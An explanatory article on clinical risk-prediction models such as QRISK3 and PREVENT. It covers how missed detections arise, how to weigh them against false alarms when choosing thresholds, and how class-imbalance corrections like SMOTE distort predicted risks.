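# Machine-learning risk prediction at clinical check-ups: missed detections and the evidence needed before use

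## What does a clinical risk model do, and what counts as a missed detection?

A clinical risk model is a formula or trained neural network that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease now or will develop it within a stated number of years. Clinics use these models to decide who should get further tests or care, such as a blood test, a scan, a referral or a drug. Older models use about a dozen facts that a nurse can collect in one visit. Machine learning has added models that use raw images and recordings. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that screens for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, using tracings recorded while the heart is beating normally.

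Before a clinic can act on a predicted probability, somebody has to choose a threshold, the predicted risk at or above which the clinic flags a patient for the next step. A missed detection, or false negative, is a patient below the threshold who has the disease or later develops it. A false alarm, or false positive, is a flagged patient who neither has the disease nor later develops it. Most people at a check-up are well, so false alarms usually outnumber missed detections many times over. Missed detections are also harder to notice, because patients who aren't flagged don't get the follow-up test that could have found the disease.

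### One man's check-up

England's NHS Health Check aims to prevent heart disease, stroke, diabetes and some other conditions in people aged 40 to 74 who have not been diagnosed with any of them, according to the *NHS Health Check quarterly statistics*. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) includes a sample patient for QRISK3, a formula that estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke over the next ten years. He is a white man of 48 who smokes fewer than ten cigarettes a day, gets migraines and takes corticosteroids, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs. His visit would roughly follow the order in Shropshire Council's *NHS Health Check Crib Sheet*, with height and weight first, then blood pressure and an on-the-spot cholesterol test, then questions about smoking and family history. His body mass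 index is 29.7, his systolic blood pressure is 124 and his ratio of total to HDL cholesterol is 5.

QRISK3 attaches a weight to each of these facts. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues estimated the weights from the records of 7.9 million patients. In outline the calculation is

10-year risk = 1 − S^exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where the x's are the man's data, the w's are the weights, and S is the share of people at the formula's reference values who go ten years without the disease. The exponential means that risk factors multiply. In men of average age, taking corticosteroids multiplies the rate of disease by 1.58, and migraine multiplies it by 1.29. For this man the answer is 11%.

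NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, tells doctors to offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to patients who score 10% or more, so the man is offered one. He scored 6.4% under the previous formula, QRISK2, which did not include migraine or corticosteroids. A clinic still using QRISK2 would have given him lifestyle advice and, on the NHS Health Check pathway, recalled him in five years. NICE does tell doctors not to rule out a statin merely because the score is under 10% if the patient has an informed preference for one or the score may be too low, but this safeguard only works when somebody suspects the score is wrong.

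The same visit uses a cruder rule to decide who is tested for diabetes. Shropshire Council reserves the HbA1c test, which reflects average blood sugar over recent weeks, for people with high blood pressure or a body mass index of 30 or more (27.5 for people of Asian ethnicity). This man's index of 29.7 is just below the threshold, so the check-up will miss diabetes if he has it without knowing.

### Disease now and disease later

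The diabetes filter is diagnostic because it is used to detect disease that is present on the day. The American Diabetes Association's risk test is also diagnostic and began as six questions that people can answer without a laboratory. Neural networks that score mammograms are usually diagnostic too, since they estimate how likely an image is to show cancer. QRISK3, by contrast, is prognostic because it estimates the chance that a person will develop disease within ten years.

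PREVENT, a set of equations from the American Heart Association, does a similar job in the United States. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, list the risk bands of the 2026 American guideline: low under 3%, borderline from 3% to just under 5%, intermediate from 5% to just under 10%, and high from 10%. The guideline recommends a statin from 5% upward. This threshold is half the English one, but the two can't be compared directly because the scores count different events. The PREVENT estimate used here covers heart attacks and strokes. QRISK3 also counts angina and transient ischaemic attacks (brief, stroke-like episodes), and those two made up more than half of the events that Hippisley-Cox and colleagues used to derive it.

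How a miss can be identified depends on whether the model diagnoses a current condition or predicts a future one. A blood test can check a diagnostic score for diabetes within days. Checking a ten-year forecast takes ten years, during which patients move away, die of other causes or start treatment. It also requires an agreed time limit, so a heart attack in year eleven does not count as a miss for a ten-year model.

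Suppose QRISK3, a prognostic model, gives a woman a risk of 8%, her doctor does not offer a statin, and she has a stroke six years later. Her stroke does not prove the forecast wrong. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the risk a model assigns to one person is the rate of the event among people with the same predictor values. Out of 1,000 people at 8%, about 80 should have an event, and she is one of them. A total of 160 events, or 30, would be evidence against the forecast.

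A patient has no single true risk that the model could have found, because everyone belongs to an unlimited number of groups and the risk differs between them. The 48-year-old man belongs to a broad group of light smokers with his weight and cholesterol, and to a narrower group whose members also have migraines and take corticosteroids. The correct rate could be 6.4% for the broad group and 11% for the narrower one.

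Barreñada and colleagues measured how much a patient's estimated risk depends on choices made in building the model. They trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the statistical method, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the data, and applied them to the same 100 patients. On average, the models ranked patients very well. Yet even with 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average. At a threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of the models led to a different decision from the majority. Malignancy was common in those data (37%), and the researchers expect narrower spreads for rarer diseases, but different models could still place a patient near the threshold on opposite sides of it. Which patients a clinic misses therefore depends partly on which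 of several good models it uses.

An audit would still count the woman who had the stroke as a missed detection. Her predicted risk of 8% was below the threshold, so she was not offered treatment, and she turned out to be a positive case, meaning someone who has or develops the condition. A missed detection depends on both the decision and the outcome, so a good forecast can still lead to one. If 1,000 people each have an 8% risk and the threshold is 10%, a model that estimates their risk perfectly will still miss about 80 positive cases.

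### Ten thousand people and one diabetes score

To define the performance measures, suppose 10,000 adults come for check-ups and 4% of them have undiagnosed diabetes, the share that *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports for a large American survey sample. A clinic calculates a diabetes score for each adult, then compares it with the result of a blood test.

| | Diabetes | No diabetes | Total |
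|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 2,400 | 2,720 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 7,200 | 7,280 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the tested population who are positive cases, here 4%. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the tool flags, here 320 of 400, or 80%. The share missed is one minus sensitivity, or 20%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool does not flag, here 7,200 of 9,600, or 75%.

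These figures are calculated separately for people with and without the disease, but nobody in the consulting room knows yet which group a patient belongs to. Predictive values instead group people by the model's result. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 320 of 2,720, or 11.8%. Negative predictive value is the share of people below the threshold who do not have it, here 7,200 of 7,280, or 98.9%.

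The negative predictive value can be very misleading. A patient who scores below the threshold may reasonably find it reassuring, even though the model misses one case in five. The value is high mainly because diabetes is uncommon in this group. 96% of these people don't have it, so a test that picked people at random would also have a negative predictive value of about 96%. Real tools show the same pattern. *Translation and Validation of American Diabetes Association Diabetes Risk Test* reports that the original questionnaire had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 67%, with a positive predictive value of 10% and a negative predictive value of 99%.

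Accuracy, the share of all people whom the tool classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. The score in the example correctly classifies 320 people with diabetes and 7,200 without, so it is 75.2% accurate. A model that never flags anyone would be right about all 9,600 people without diabetes, making it 96% accurate even though it misses every case. Accuracy counts a missed diagnosis and a false alarm equally, so when a disease is rare, it depends mostly on how the tool classifies people without the disease. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, examined 30 recent papers on medical classifiers and found that most did not consider how the two errors differ in harm.

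Net benefit does take account of it. It is the rate of true detections minus the rate of false alarms, after multiplying the false alarms by a weight for their relative harm:

net benefit = true detections/N − w × false alarms/N

Here N is the number of people tested and w is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of one detection. The example gives 0.032 − 0.24w, which is above zero, and so better than flagging nobody, if the benefit of one detection is greater than the harm of 7.5 false alarms. The choice of w, and therefore of the threshold, depends on a judgement about harm.

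Two further measures assess the predicted risks directly, without a threshold. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people with the disease above people without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The example contains 3.84 million such pairs (400 × 9,600), and an AUC of 0.83, the figure for the American questionnaire, would mean that the model ranks about 3.19 million of them correctly.

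Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the disease occurs. If the predictions for all 10,000 people add up to about 400 cases, the model is right on average. A stricter test is whether the predictions are right at each level of risk. For example, about one in ten people with a predicted risk of 10% should have diabetes.

### Where misses come from

The model could have missed the 80 cases because it ranked patients poorly, because its predicted risks were too low overall, or because the threshold was too high. Sensitivity is 80% whatever the cause, but each cause needs a different fix.

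When a model ranks badly, many people with the disease get scores no higher than people without it, and no threshold can separate the two groups. *Development and Validation of a Simple Risk Score* describes a diabetes score with only three variables, which had an AUC of 0.68 in a separate group of patients. At the suggested cut-off, it flagged 42% of people and found 70% of the cases. Lowering the cut-off by one point raised the share of cases found to 94%, but the score then flagged 80% of people, so a clinic might as well test all its patients.

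Fixing a model's poor ranking of patients requires better information, which can be hard to find. QR4, a proposed successor to QRISK3, added seven risk factors for both sexes and two more for women. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* reports that its C statistic, a version of the AUC for follow-up data, was 0.835 in women, compared with 0.831 for QRISK3. The gain in men was half as large. NICE's committee recommended QRISK3 but agreed that no tool is very good at distinguishing people who will have a heart attack or stroke from those who will not.

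A model can also rank patients well but miss high-risk ones because all its predicted risks are too low. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours with an AUC of 0.91. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91 because the order of patients would not change, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. Shortfalls in real models are smaller. In the test data for QRISK3, the average predicted risk was 4.7% for women and 6.4% for men, while the observed risks were 5.8% and 7.5%. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues nonetheless judged the calibration good because predicted and observed risks tracked each other closely from the lowest tenth of patients to the highest. A model may also underestimate risk more for some groups than for others. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* cites studies in which PREVENT underestimated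 risk most for Black patients and for those with Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) or no insurance.

A model that ranks people well and estimates their risks accurately will still miss people if the threshold is too high. *Evaluation of Non-Laboratory and Laboratory Prediction Models for Current and Future Diabetes* tested a Korean score at two thresholds. The score found 91% of undiagnosed cases at its original threshold and 81% at a higher one, which the researchers chose to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The higher threshold roughly doubled the share of cases missed, from 9% to 19%, but raised specificity from 40% to 58%.

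Halving every predicted risk flags the same people as doubling the threshold, so low predicted risks and a high threshold are easy to confuse. The American move from an older formula, the Pooled Cohort Equations, to PREVENT shows how the two are linked. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) compared the formulas in 6,098 adults over about ten years. They ranked people equally well, with C statistics of 0.730 and 0.727, but the older one predicted far too many events. The number that occurred was only 50% to 64% of the number it predicted, depending on the risk band, compared with 81% to 115% for PREVENT. At the old threshold of 7.5%, PREVENT's lower risks would have meant that many people were no longer recommended statins, and the guideline lowered the threshold to 5%.

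At a 5% risk threshold, PREVENT flagged 300 of the 366 people who later had a heart attack or stroke and missed 66. The older formula, at 7.5%, missed 53 but flagged 291 more people overall. At a 10% threshold, PREVENT would have missed 197, more than half. These counts probably make PREVENT look slightly better than it is, because it was built partly with data from the same study. Many participants also started statins during the study, which may have prevented some events.

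Mount Sinai's *Current Heart Attack Screening Tools Are Not Optimal* reports a much worse figure, from 465 patients under 66 who had just had a first heart attack. Two days before the heart attack, PREVENT would have classed 61% of them as low or borderline risk, and the older formula 45%. The researchers set the upper limit of borderline risk at 7.5%, not the 2026 guideline's 5%, and younger patients tend to have low ten-year risks regardless of the condition of their arteries. The study included only people who had had a heart attack, so the researchers could measure how many cases a threshold misses but not how many healthy people a lower threshold would flag.

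## What harm does a missed detection do, and how should it be weighed against a false alarm?

A missed detection leaves the patient's disease as it was, so the harm depends on what the patient and the doctor do next. Often treatment is delayed. If the 48-year-old man in the earlier example has diabetes, it goes untreated until something else reveals it. A missed tumour can also lead to treatment in the wrong place. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, point out that a woman whose ovarian cancer looks benign may have her operation under a general surgeon instead of in a specialist cancer unit.

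A falsely low score can leave someone worse off than no check-up. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) told survey participants that a false negative may lead patients to dismiss symptoms. A man told that his diabetes risk is low may blame his thirst on a hot summer, and a doctor who sees the score in his notes may agree. Without the check-up, he would not have had a low score as a reason to delay seeking care.

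### When a tool advises against a test

Some tools advise doctors to skip a test they would normally order, so a missed detection deprives the patient of care they would otherwise have had. Schinkel, Reijers and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms*, set out a way to judge the harm from one such tool. Their model estimates the probability that an emergency department patient's blood culture, a laboratory test for microbes in the blood, will come back positive. It recommends against a culture when that probability is below 5%. The developers chose this threshold because they considered any higher chance of missing a positive culture clinically unacceptable.

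The researchers plan to apply the model to past records from a 500-bed Dutch hospital, where doctors took the cultures anyway. They will pick out the positive cultures that the model had given a less than 5% chance of being positive. They will then exclude contaminated samples and patients for whom the tool would not be used, such as those with a suspected infection of the heart lining. Two reviewers will answer nine questions about each remaining case. Three are about whether the patient might have had the wrong antibiotic, one that was too narrow, or too short a course. The others cover unnecessary and possibly invasive tests, missed admissions, extra days in hospital, worse outcomes, overall harm and cost. Reviewers will score each answer on a three-point scale with no neutral option, and two independent specialists will settle large disagreements. In earlier tests the model had a sensitivity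 above 95%, and about 11% of cultures were positive, so the reviewers expect to read about 0.6% of cases.

The April 2026 paper describes the method and has no results. The scores will be expert opinions about what would have happened without a culture, which nobody can observe, and specialists in another hospital might judge the same cases differently. The protocol also deliberately leaves out overdiagnosis and overtreatment, because fear of missed infections makes doctors reluctant to use the tool. It can therefore estimate the harm of missed infections but not the harm of false alarms.

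A clinic could adapt the questions for check-ups, for example by asking whether a missed patient would have started a statin or ignored chest pain. Finding the missed cases would be much harder. Bloodstream infections cause harm within days, and every patient in the Dutch data had a blood culture. The harm from missed diabetes can take years to appear, and most people below the threshold never have the blood test.

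### What makes a miss worse or milder

Haimerl and Reich describe four versions of a screening test with the same error rates but different harms from those errors. A miss is worst when the disease moves quickly to a stage where treatment rarely works. It matters less if a further test is likely to catch the disease, though how much less depends on the quality of that test. A miss does even less harm when the disease is slow and less severe. False alarms become the greater concern in the last version, where the disease is also slow but a positive result leads to a biopsy or treatment that can injure the patient. Haimerl and Reich give only the rough direction of these differences, without measured harms.

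Missed type 2 diabetes tends to cause harm relatively slowly, and the NHS Health Check pathway offers another chance to detect it after five years. A missed risk of heart attack may leave no such chance, because the first heart attack can be fatal.

The harm of a miss also depends on whether early treatment works. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites the MRC OV05/EORTC 55955 trial, in women already treated for ovarian cancer. A rise in CA-125, a blood marker, allowed doctors to start chemotherapy earlier, but overall survival did not improve. A tool that missed all of those early rises would have had very poor sensitivity, but the misses would have had little effect on how long the women lived. The trial concerned relapse, not screening, but the same question applies to a check-up tool.

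ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, distinguishes an error from the harm it may cause. Haimerl and Reich explain that a false negative is a hazardous situation under the standard, and that the probability of harm is the chance of the error multiplied by the chance that it leads to harm. In the diabetes example, the tool misses 80 people out of 10,000. If one in ten of those 80 suffered lasting damage before diagnosis, a figure chosen only for illustration, the missed detections would harm eight people.

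### From harms to a threshold

Suppose a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, and a patient's predicted risk is p. If the clinic does not flag the patient, the chance of a miss is p and the expected harm is p × k. If the clinic does flag the patient, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − p, which is also the expected harm, because a false alarm counts as one unit. Flagging does less harm when

p × k > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + k)

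A k of 19 gives a threshold of 5%, a k of 99 gives 1%, and a k of 1 gives 50%. The same rule can give k from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His threshold implies a k of 4, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

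The harm of a miss here means the extra harm compared with finding the disease, because patients can still do badly after a correct diagnosis. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Wynants and colleagues estimate that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of women whose cancer is found. They also estimate that 5% of women who have surgery for a benign tumour suffer a serious complication, such as a blood clot in the lung. Detection therefore spares 80 of every 100 women with cancer from death or severe illness. This makes a miss 16 times as harmful as a false alarm and puts the risk threshold at 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Without subtracting the 15, the ratio would be 19 and the threshold 5%.

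Those inputs are rough, but a threshold chosen without them still implies a value of k, which nobody has examined. For example, minimising total errors treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and on the same ADNEX data it gives a threshold of 31%. Moving from 6% to 31% raises the share of cancers missed from 2% to 12% and lowers the share of benign tumours flagged from 39% to 15%. Among 1,000 such women, 410 of them with cancer, the estimates above imply that errors would cause about 18 deaths or cases of severe illness at 6% and about 44 at 31%.

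Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the optimal threshold in 1975, but *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports that people who choose thresholds in practice have generally not used their result. Machine-learning researchers often classify anyone at 50% or above as positive, a convention with no clear principle behind it. Others maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, as the researchers who tested the Korean diabetes score did. This method implicitly sets k to the number of people without the disease divided by the number with it. At a prevalence of 4%, k is 24, which might be a sensible value for diabetes, but only by luck. If half the patients had the disease, the same method would give the two errors equal weight.

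The value of k does not need to be exact. Haimerl and Reich simulated classifiers of varying quality, using a ratio that multiplies k by the number of people with the disease and divides by the number without it. They set each threshold as if this ratio were 1, then calculated the expected harm if it was really something else. When the true ratio was 2, the wrong threshold increased expected harm by only 7% to 11%. When it was 10, expected harm doubled for the best classifier and almost tripled for the worst. A clinic that is unsure whether k is 20 or 40 can therefore probably use either value, but one that has never discussed k could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

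The formula also assumes that the predicted risks are correct. If a model predicts half the true risk, a patient at the 5% threshold has a true risk of 10%, and the clinic is in effect using a k of 9 instead of the 19 it intended.

For prognostic scores, the weighting must also account for how often treatment works. A statin prevents only some heart attacks, so the benefit of flagging a future case is smaller than the harm of the heart attack. The American statin threshold of 5% implies that the average benefit of a statin to people who would otherwise have a heart attack, including those for whom the drug fails, is 19 times the harm of giving one to someone who would not. It therefore implies that a heart attack is more than 19 times as bad as an unneeded prescription.

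### When is the tool better than testing everyone?

Net benefit, defined earlier with a weight w for each false alarm, uses the same ratio, since w is 1/k. Written in terms of the threshold t, the formula is

net benefit = true detections/N − (false alarms/N) × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 5%, t/(1 − t) is 1/19. The diabetes tool finds 320 of the 400 cases among 10,000 people and raises 2,400 false alarms, so its net benefit is 0.032 − 0.24/19, or 0.019. This is equivalent to finding 19 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms.

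| Policy | Net benefit if k = 19 | Net benefit if k = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Test the people the tool flags | 0.019 | 0.0296 |
| Test everyone | −0.011 | 0.0303 |
| Test no one | 0 | 0 |

Compared with testing everyone, the tool spares 7,200 people without diabetes a blood test and misses 80 people who have it. If k is 19, those 80 misses weigh as much as 1,520 false alarms, far fewer than the 7,200 the tool avoids, so the tool is better. If k is 99, they weigh as much as 7,920 false alarms, more than the tool avoids, so the clinic should test everyone.

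The two policies do equally well at a k of 90. The tool is better than testing no one when k is above 7.5, so it is worth using for any k between 7.5 and 90, which corresponds to a risk threshold between 11.8% and 1.1%. These limits are the rates of diabetes among the people it flags and the people it does not. With a threshold above 11.8%, even the flagged group's average risk would be too low to justify a blood test, while with a threshold of 1%, the unflagged group's would be high enough. A blood test does so little harm that a k above 90 is quite plausible for diabetes, and a clinic should consider this before it buys a tool to limit who gets the test.

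This comparison keeps the tool's cut-off fixed. A clinic that believed k was 99 could lower the cut-off, and the tool might then be better than testing everyone. A decision curve takes this into account. Researchers choose a range of cut-offs, reclassify the patients at each one, count the true detections and false alarms, and plot the net benefit using the weight for that cut-off. They add a line for treating everyone and a flat line at zero for treating no one. The tool is useful at cut-offs where its curve is above both lines.

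The range of thresholds plotted has to suit the disease. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, on screening for opioid misuse, plots thresholds from 5% to 50%. In the diabetes example, the line for testing everyone falls to zero at a threshold of 4%, which is the prevalence, so a plot that began at 5% would leave out every threshold at which testing everyone is worth considering. Wynants and colleagues suggest basing the range on the highest and lowest numbers of false alarms that people would tolerate to find one case.

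### Why not catch every case?

A clinic can reach 100% sensitivity with any tool by flagging everybody, but the extra false alarms also do harm. In the ADNEX example, that harm includes surgical complications in women who never had cancer.

Overdiagnosis, which means finding a disease that would never have made the patient ill, is harder to see. Dennison and colleagues told their participants that overdiagnosed patients have treatment they did not need and believe that screening saved their lives. Sensitivity and net benefit both count an overdiagnosed cancer as a true detection, so a tool that finds more harmless cancers can score higher than one that leaves them undetected. Researchers cannot use either measure to settle an argument about overdiagnosis until they decide which cancers were worth finding.

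False alarms can also delay care for people who are ill. Suppose the clinic in the diabetes example can carry out 200 blood tests a week. Testing the 2,720 flagged people would take about 14 weeks, and testing everyone would take 50. If the clinic tested people in random order, those with diabetes would wait an average of about 7 weeks when only flagged people were tested and 25 weeks when everyone was. Wynants and colleagues therefore suggest giving false alarms more weight in health systems with long waiting lists. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that a clinic with a fixed budget may instead set the threshold by the number of patients it can handle. The harm ratio then doesn't affect who gets a test this year, but it still bears on whether the clinic should ask for more money.

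Staff also have limited attention for alerts. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows clinical teams the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds before they choose one. A team may reasonably accept more missed detections if a lower threshold would produce so many alerts that staff learn to ignore them.

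A threshold set to miss very few cases can also make a tool almost useless. Pucher, Kanjilal and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting persistent fever in patients with cancer receiving antibiotics*, built models for hospital patients who still had a fever a day or more after starting antibiotics. The models estimate whether the fever will continue into the third day, when doctors often order scans or stronger drugs. At the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, one of the better models missed 30% of persistent fevers in data from the German hospital where the researchers developed it. They then moved that model's threshold to reach higher sensitivities.

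| Target sensitivity | Persistent fevers missed | Specificity | Patients classed as low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 10% | 38% | 22.9% |
| At least 98% | 3% | 16% | 8.8% |

Even at the safest setting, 18% of the small group of patients who remained later had a persistent fever. At low thresholds, the models offered little more net benefit than treating everyone as high risk. Pucher and colleagues concluded that doctors should not use the predictions alone to withhold scans or cut back antibiotics.

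Persistent fever was far more common in that hospital (54% of stays) than undiagnosed diabetes is at a check-up, so the figures need converting. With the same sensitivity and specificity as the safest setting, a diabetes tool would class about 15% of people as low risk, and fewer than 1% of them would have the disease, a much smaller share than in the hospital's low-risk group. The other 85% would still need a blood test, so the clinic would have to decide whether sparing 15% of people the test justified using the tool.

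People who put misses first can reply that a follow-up test corrects most false alarms, whereas a miss may go uncorrected until the patient is seriously ill. Patients also give misses more weight than false alarms. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, a study of bowel cancer screening by CT scan, patients and professionals were on average willing to accept 2,250 extra false positives, each of which could mean an unnecessary colonoscopy, to find one more cancer. They would accept only six to find one more polyp. In an earlier mammography study, the figure was 500 false positives per extra cancer. If these numbers are taken as values of k, the thresholds are about 0.04% for bowel cancer, 14% for a polyp and 0.2% for breast cancer.

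Much of this dispute is about the size of k, and the formula works with either side's value. It handles queues less well, because each additional false alarm does more harm when more people are already waiting. A k that is right for a clinic with spare capacity will be too high for the same clinic after a month of flagging many patients.

### Who should set k?

At present, the developer often decides how to weigh missed detections against false alarms. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), a Swedish survey of physicians and the public, notes that developers largely set performance targets and that it is often unclear how far they consider what users want. This is a poor arrangement because a developer does not know how long the local waiting list is or what the follow-up test will be.

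The public could be asked how to weigh the two errors instead, but the answers are hard to use. Dennison and colleagues asked 1,018 UK adults to choose repeatedly between two imaginary cancer screening programmes and no screening. For each programme, participants saw how many people out of 1,000 would avoid cancer or death over a lifetime of screening, and how many would have a false positive, a false negative or an overdiagnosis. The researchers estimated how much each outcome influenced the choices.

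One false negative counted about as much as 11 false positives, though the published estimates are rounded so heavily that the ratio could be from 9 to 15. The survey listed deaths separately, and one death counted as much as 12 or 13 false negatives, which helps explain why the ratio differs so much from the figure of 2,250. The ratio of 11 is closer to the value people place on a delayed diagnosis apart from any death it causes. A clinic that used it as k would leave out deaths, the most important part of the harm.

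A bigger difficulty is that only about a quarter of participants weighed benefits against harms in the way the formula requires. About two-thirds belonged to groups that would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers and no deaths, and no value of k can describe that preference.

Some participants may not have understood the question. Most found the task difficult, and the researchers had dropped their comprehension questions because these intimidated people and led some to quit. Overdiagnosis had little influence on participants' choices, perhaps because they had thought about it and cared little, or perhaps because the idea was unfamiliar. In the preparatory work for *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, by contrast, 100 people from the target population put overdiagnosis among their four priorities, along with false positives, false negatives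 and deaths.

*A Review of Studies Examining Stated Preferences for Cancer Screening* found that people tend to prefer false positives to false negatives. But doctors cannot reliably guess what their patients want. The review also describes a bowel cancer screening study by the same researchers, in which physicians often predicted that patients would prefer no screening when the patients wanted it.

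Guideline panels are better placed than developers to weigh harms across a population, and they generally recognise that missed detections and false alarms differ. But *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* criticises a guideline threshold that does not vary with the patient's age or other illnesses, both of which can change the harm of an error. A frail man of 74 with kidney disease and a healthy woman of 45 may have the same predicted risk but stand to gain very different amounts from treatment.

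Check-ups would probably work best with a default threshold set by a panel or health service, provided patients also see their predicted risk and can depart from the default. Wynants and colleagues favour showing a calibrated risk where there is time for a shared decision, because it lets patients apply their own thresholds. NICE already allows this for statins when the predicted risk is below 10%. The case for individual choice is strongest when the patient bears most of the harm of a false alarm, as with a daily pill. It is weaker for a scan with a six-month waiting list, where one patient's low threshold makes others wait longer.

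## What does a model learn when positive cases are scarce?

Weighing harms gives a sensible threshold only if the predicted risks are roughly right, and a model learns those risks from past patients, most of whom did not have the disease. Positive cases can be a small proportion of the data or few in total, and developers often confuse the two.

Only 4% of people in the undiagnosed diabetes data that Andersen and colleagues used were positive cases, but the data covered 45,431 American adults, so about 1,800 had the disease. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, by Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), 9.3% of patients died, which is more than twice the proportion but only 53 deaths. A model can learn a lot from 1,800 cases, even when healthy people far outnumber them, but very little from 53. The usual remedies for a low proportion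 of cases don't add any real ones, and one of them discards the data of most other patients.

### Why most predicted risks should be low

Most risk models learn by minimising log loss, a penalty for each person in the training data. If the model gives a person a risk of p, the penalty is −ln(p) if that person has the disease and −ln(1 − p) if not. Suppose 1,000 people have identical data and 40 of them have diabetes. The model must give them all the same risk, and the total penalty is

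−40 × ln(p) − 960 × ln(1 − p)

The total is smallest when p is 0.04, the true rate, where it is 168, compared with 693 if the model gave everyone a risk of 50%. A model fitted this way to a population with 4% prevalence will therefore correctly give an average risk of about 4%, with most people below it.

Models miss positive cases because many developers keep the default threshold of 50%. At 4% prevalence, the odds that a person has diabetes are 1 to 24 before any of their data are considered. For the predicted risk to reach 50%, that person's data must be 24 times as common among people with diabetes as among people without it. Very few combinations of age, waist size and blood pressure are that informative, so the model misses nearly everyone with diabetes.

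van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, demonstrated this with simulated patients. When 1% of them had the disease, models with a 50% threshold typically had a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. In real data on ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant, a 50% threshold found 31% of the cancers. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, raised the sensitivity to around 70%, and specificity fell from 96% to somewhere between 74% and 78%.

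A developer who sees a sensitivity of zero may conclude that the model missed every case because the disease is rare. Machine-learning researchers refer to this rarity as class imbalance, and many try to correct it by changing the training data.

### Four ways to balance the data

Take the earlier example of 10,000 adults, 400 of whom have undiagnosed diabetes.

Random undersampling keeps all 400 people with diabetes and a random 400 of the 9,600 without it. The model trains on 800 people, and the developer discards the other 9,200.

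Random oversampling keeps everyone and draws repeatedly from the 400 cases until there are 9,600 of them, so each person with diabetes appears about 24 times. The training data then have 19,200 rows but no new information.

The synthetic minority over-sampling technique (SMOTE) creates artificial cases. It picks a person with diabetes, finds the five other people with diabetes whose data are most similar, chooses one of them at random and places a new case at a random point on the line between the two. If the first person is 50 with a body mass index of 30, the second is 60 with an index of 35, and the random point is 40% of the way from the first to the second, the artificial patient is 54 with an index of 32. The developer repeats this until there are 9,200 artificial patients. Andersen and colleagues warn that some of them may be impossible, because a point halfway between two categories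 or two linked laboratory values may not describe any real person.

Class weights change the penalty without changing the data. The developer multiplies the log loss for each person with diabetes by 24, so the 400 cases together count as much as the 9,600 other people. For a model that only minimises log loss, this has the same effect as including each case 24 times.

*What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine-learning models for surgery, found that 72% of studies predicted an outcome that affected fewer than 20% of patients, and 42% predicted one that affected fewer than 5%. Over half of the studies with imbalanced data made no correction, and most of the others resampled. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 34,000 works that cite the original paper on SMOTE, a resampling method.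 Medicine was the largest field in their random sample of applications, with 37%.

### How balancing distorts the risks

By Bayes' theorem, a person's odds of having the disease are the product of two ratios:

odds = (cases ÷ non-cases) × (how common the person's data are among cases ÷ how common they are among non-cases)

Random undersampling and oversampling do not systematically alter the second ratio, because they pick people without looking at their data. They change the first from 400/9,600, which is 1/24, to 1. Balancing therefore multiplies every person's odds by

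(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence = 0.96 ÷ 0.04 = 24

Someone with a true risk of 1% has odds of 1/99. The balanced model gives odds of 24/99, which is a risk of 24/123, or 19.5%.

| True risk | Risk predicted after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 19.5% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 72.7% |
| 20% | 85.7% |

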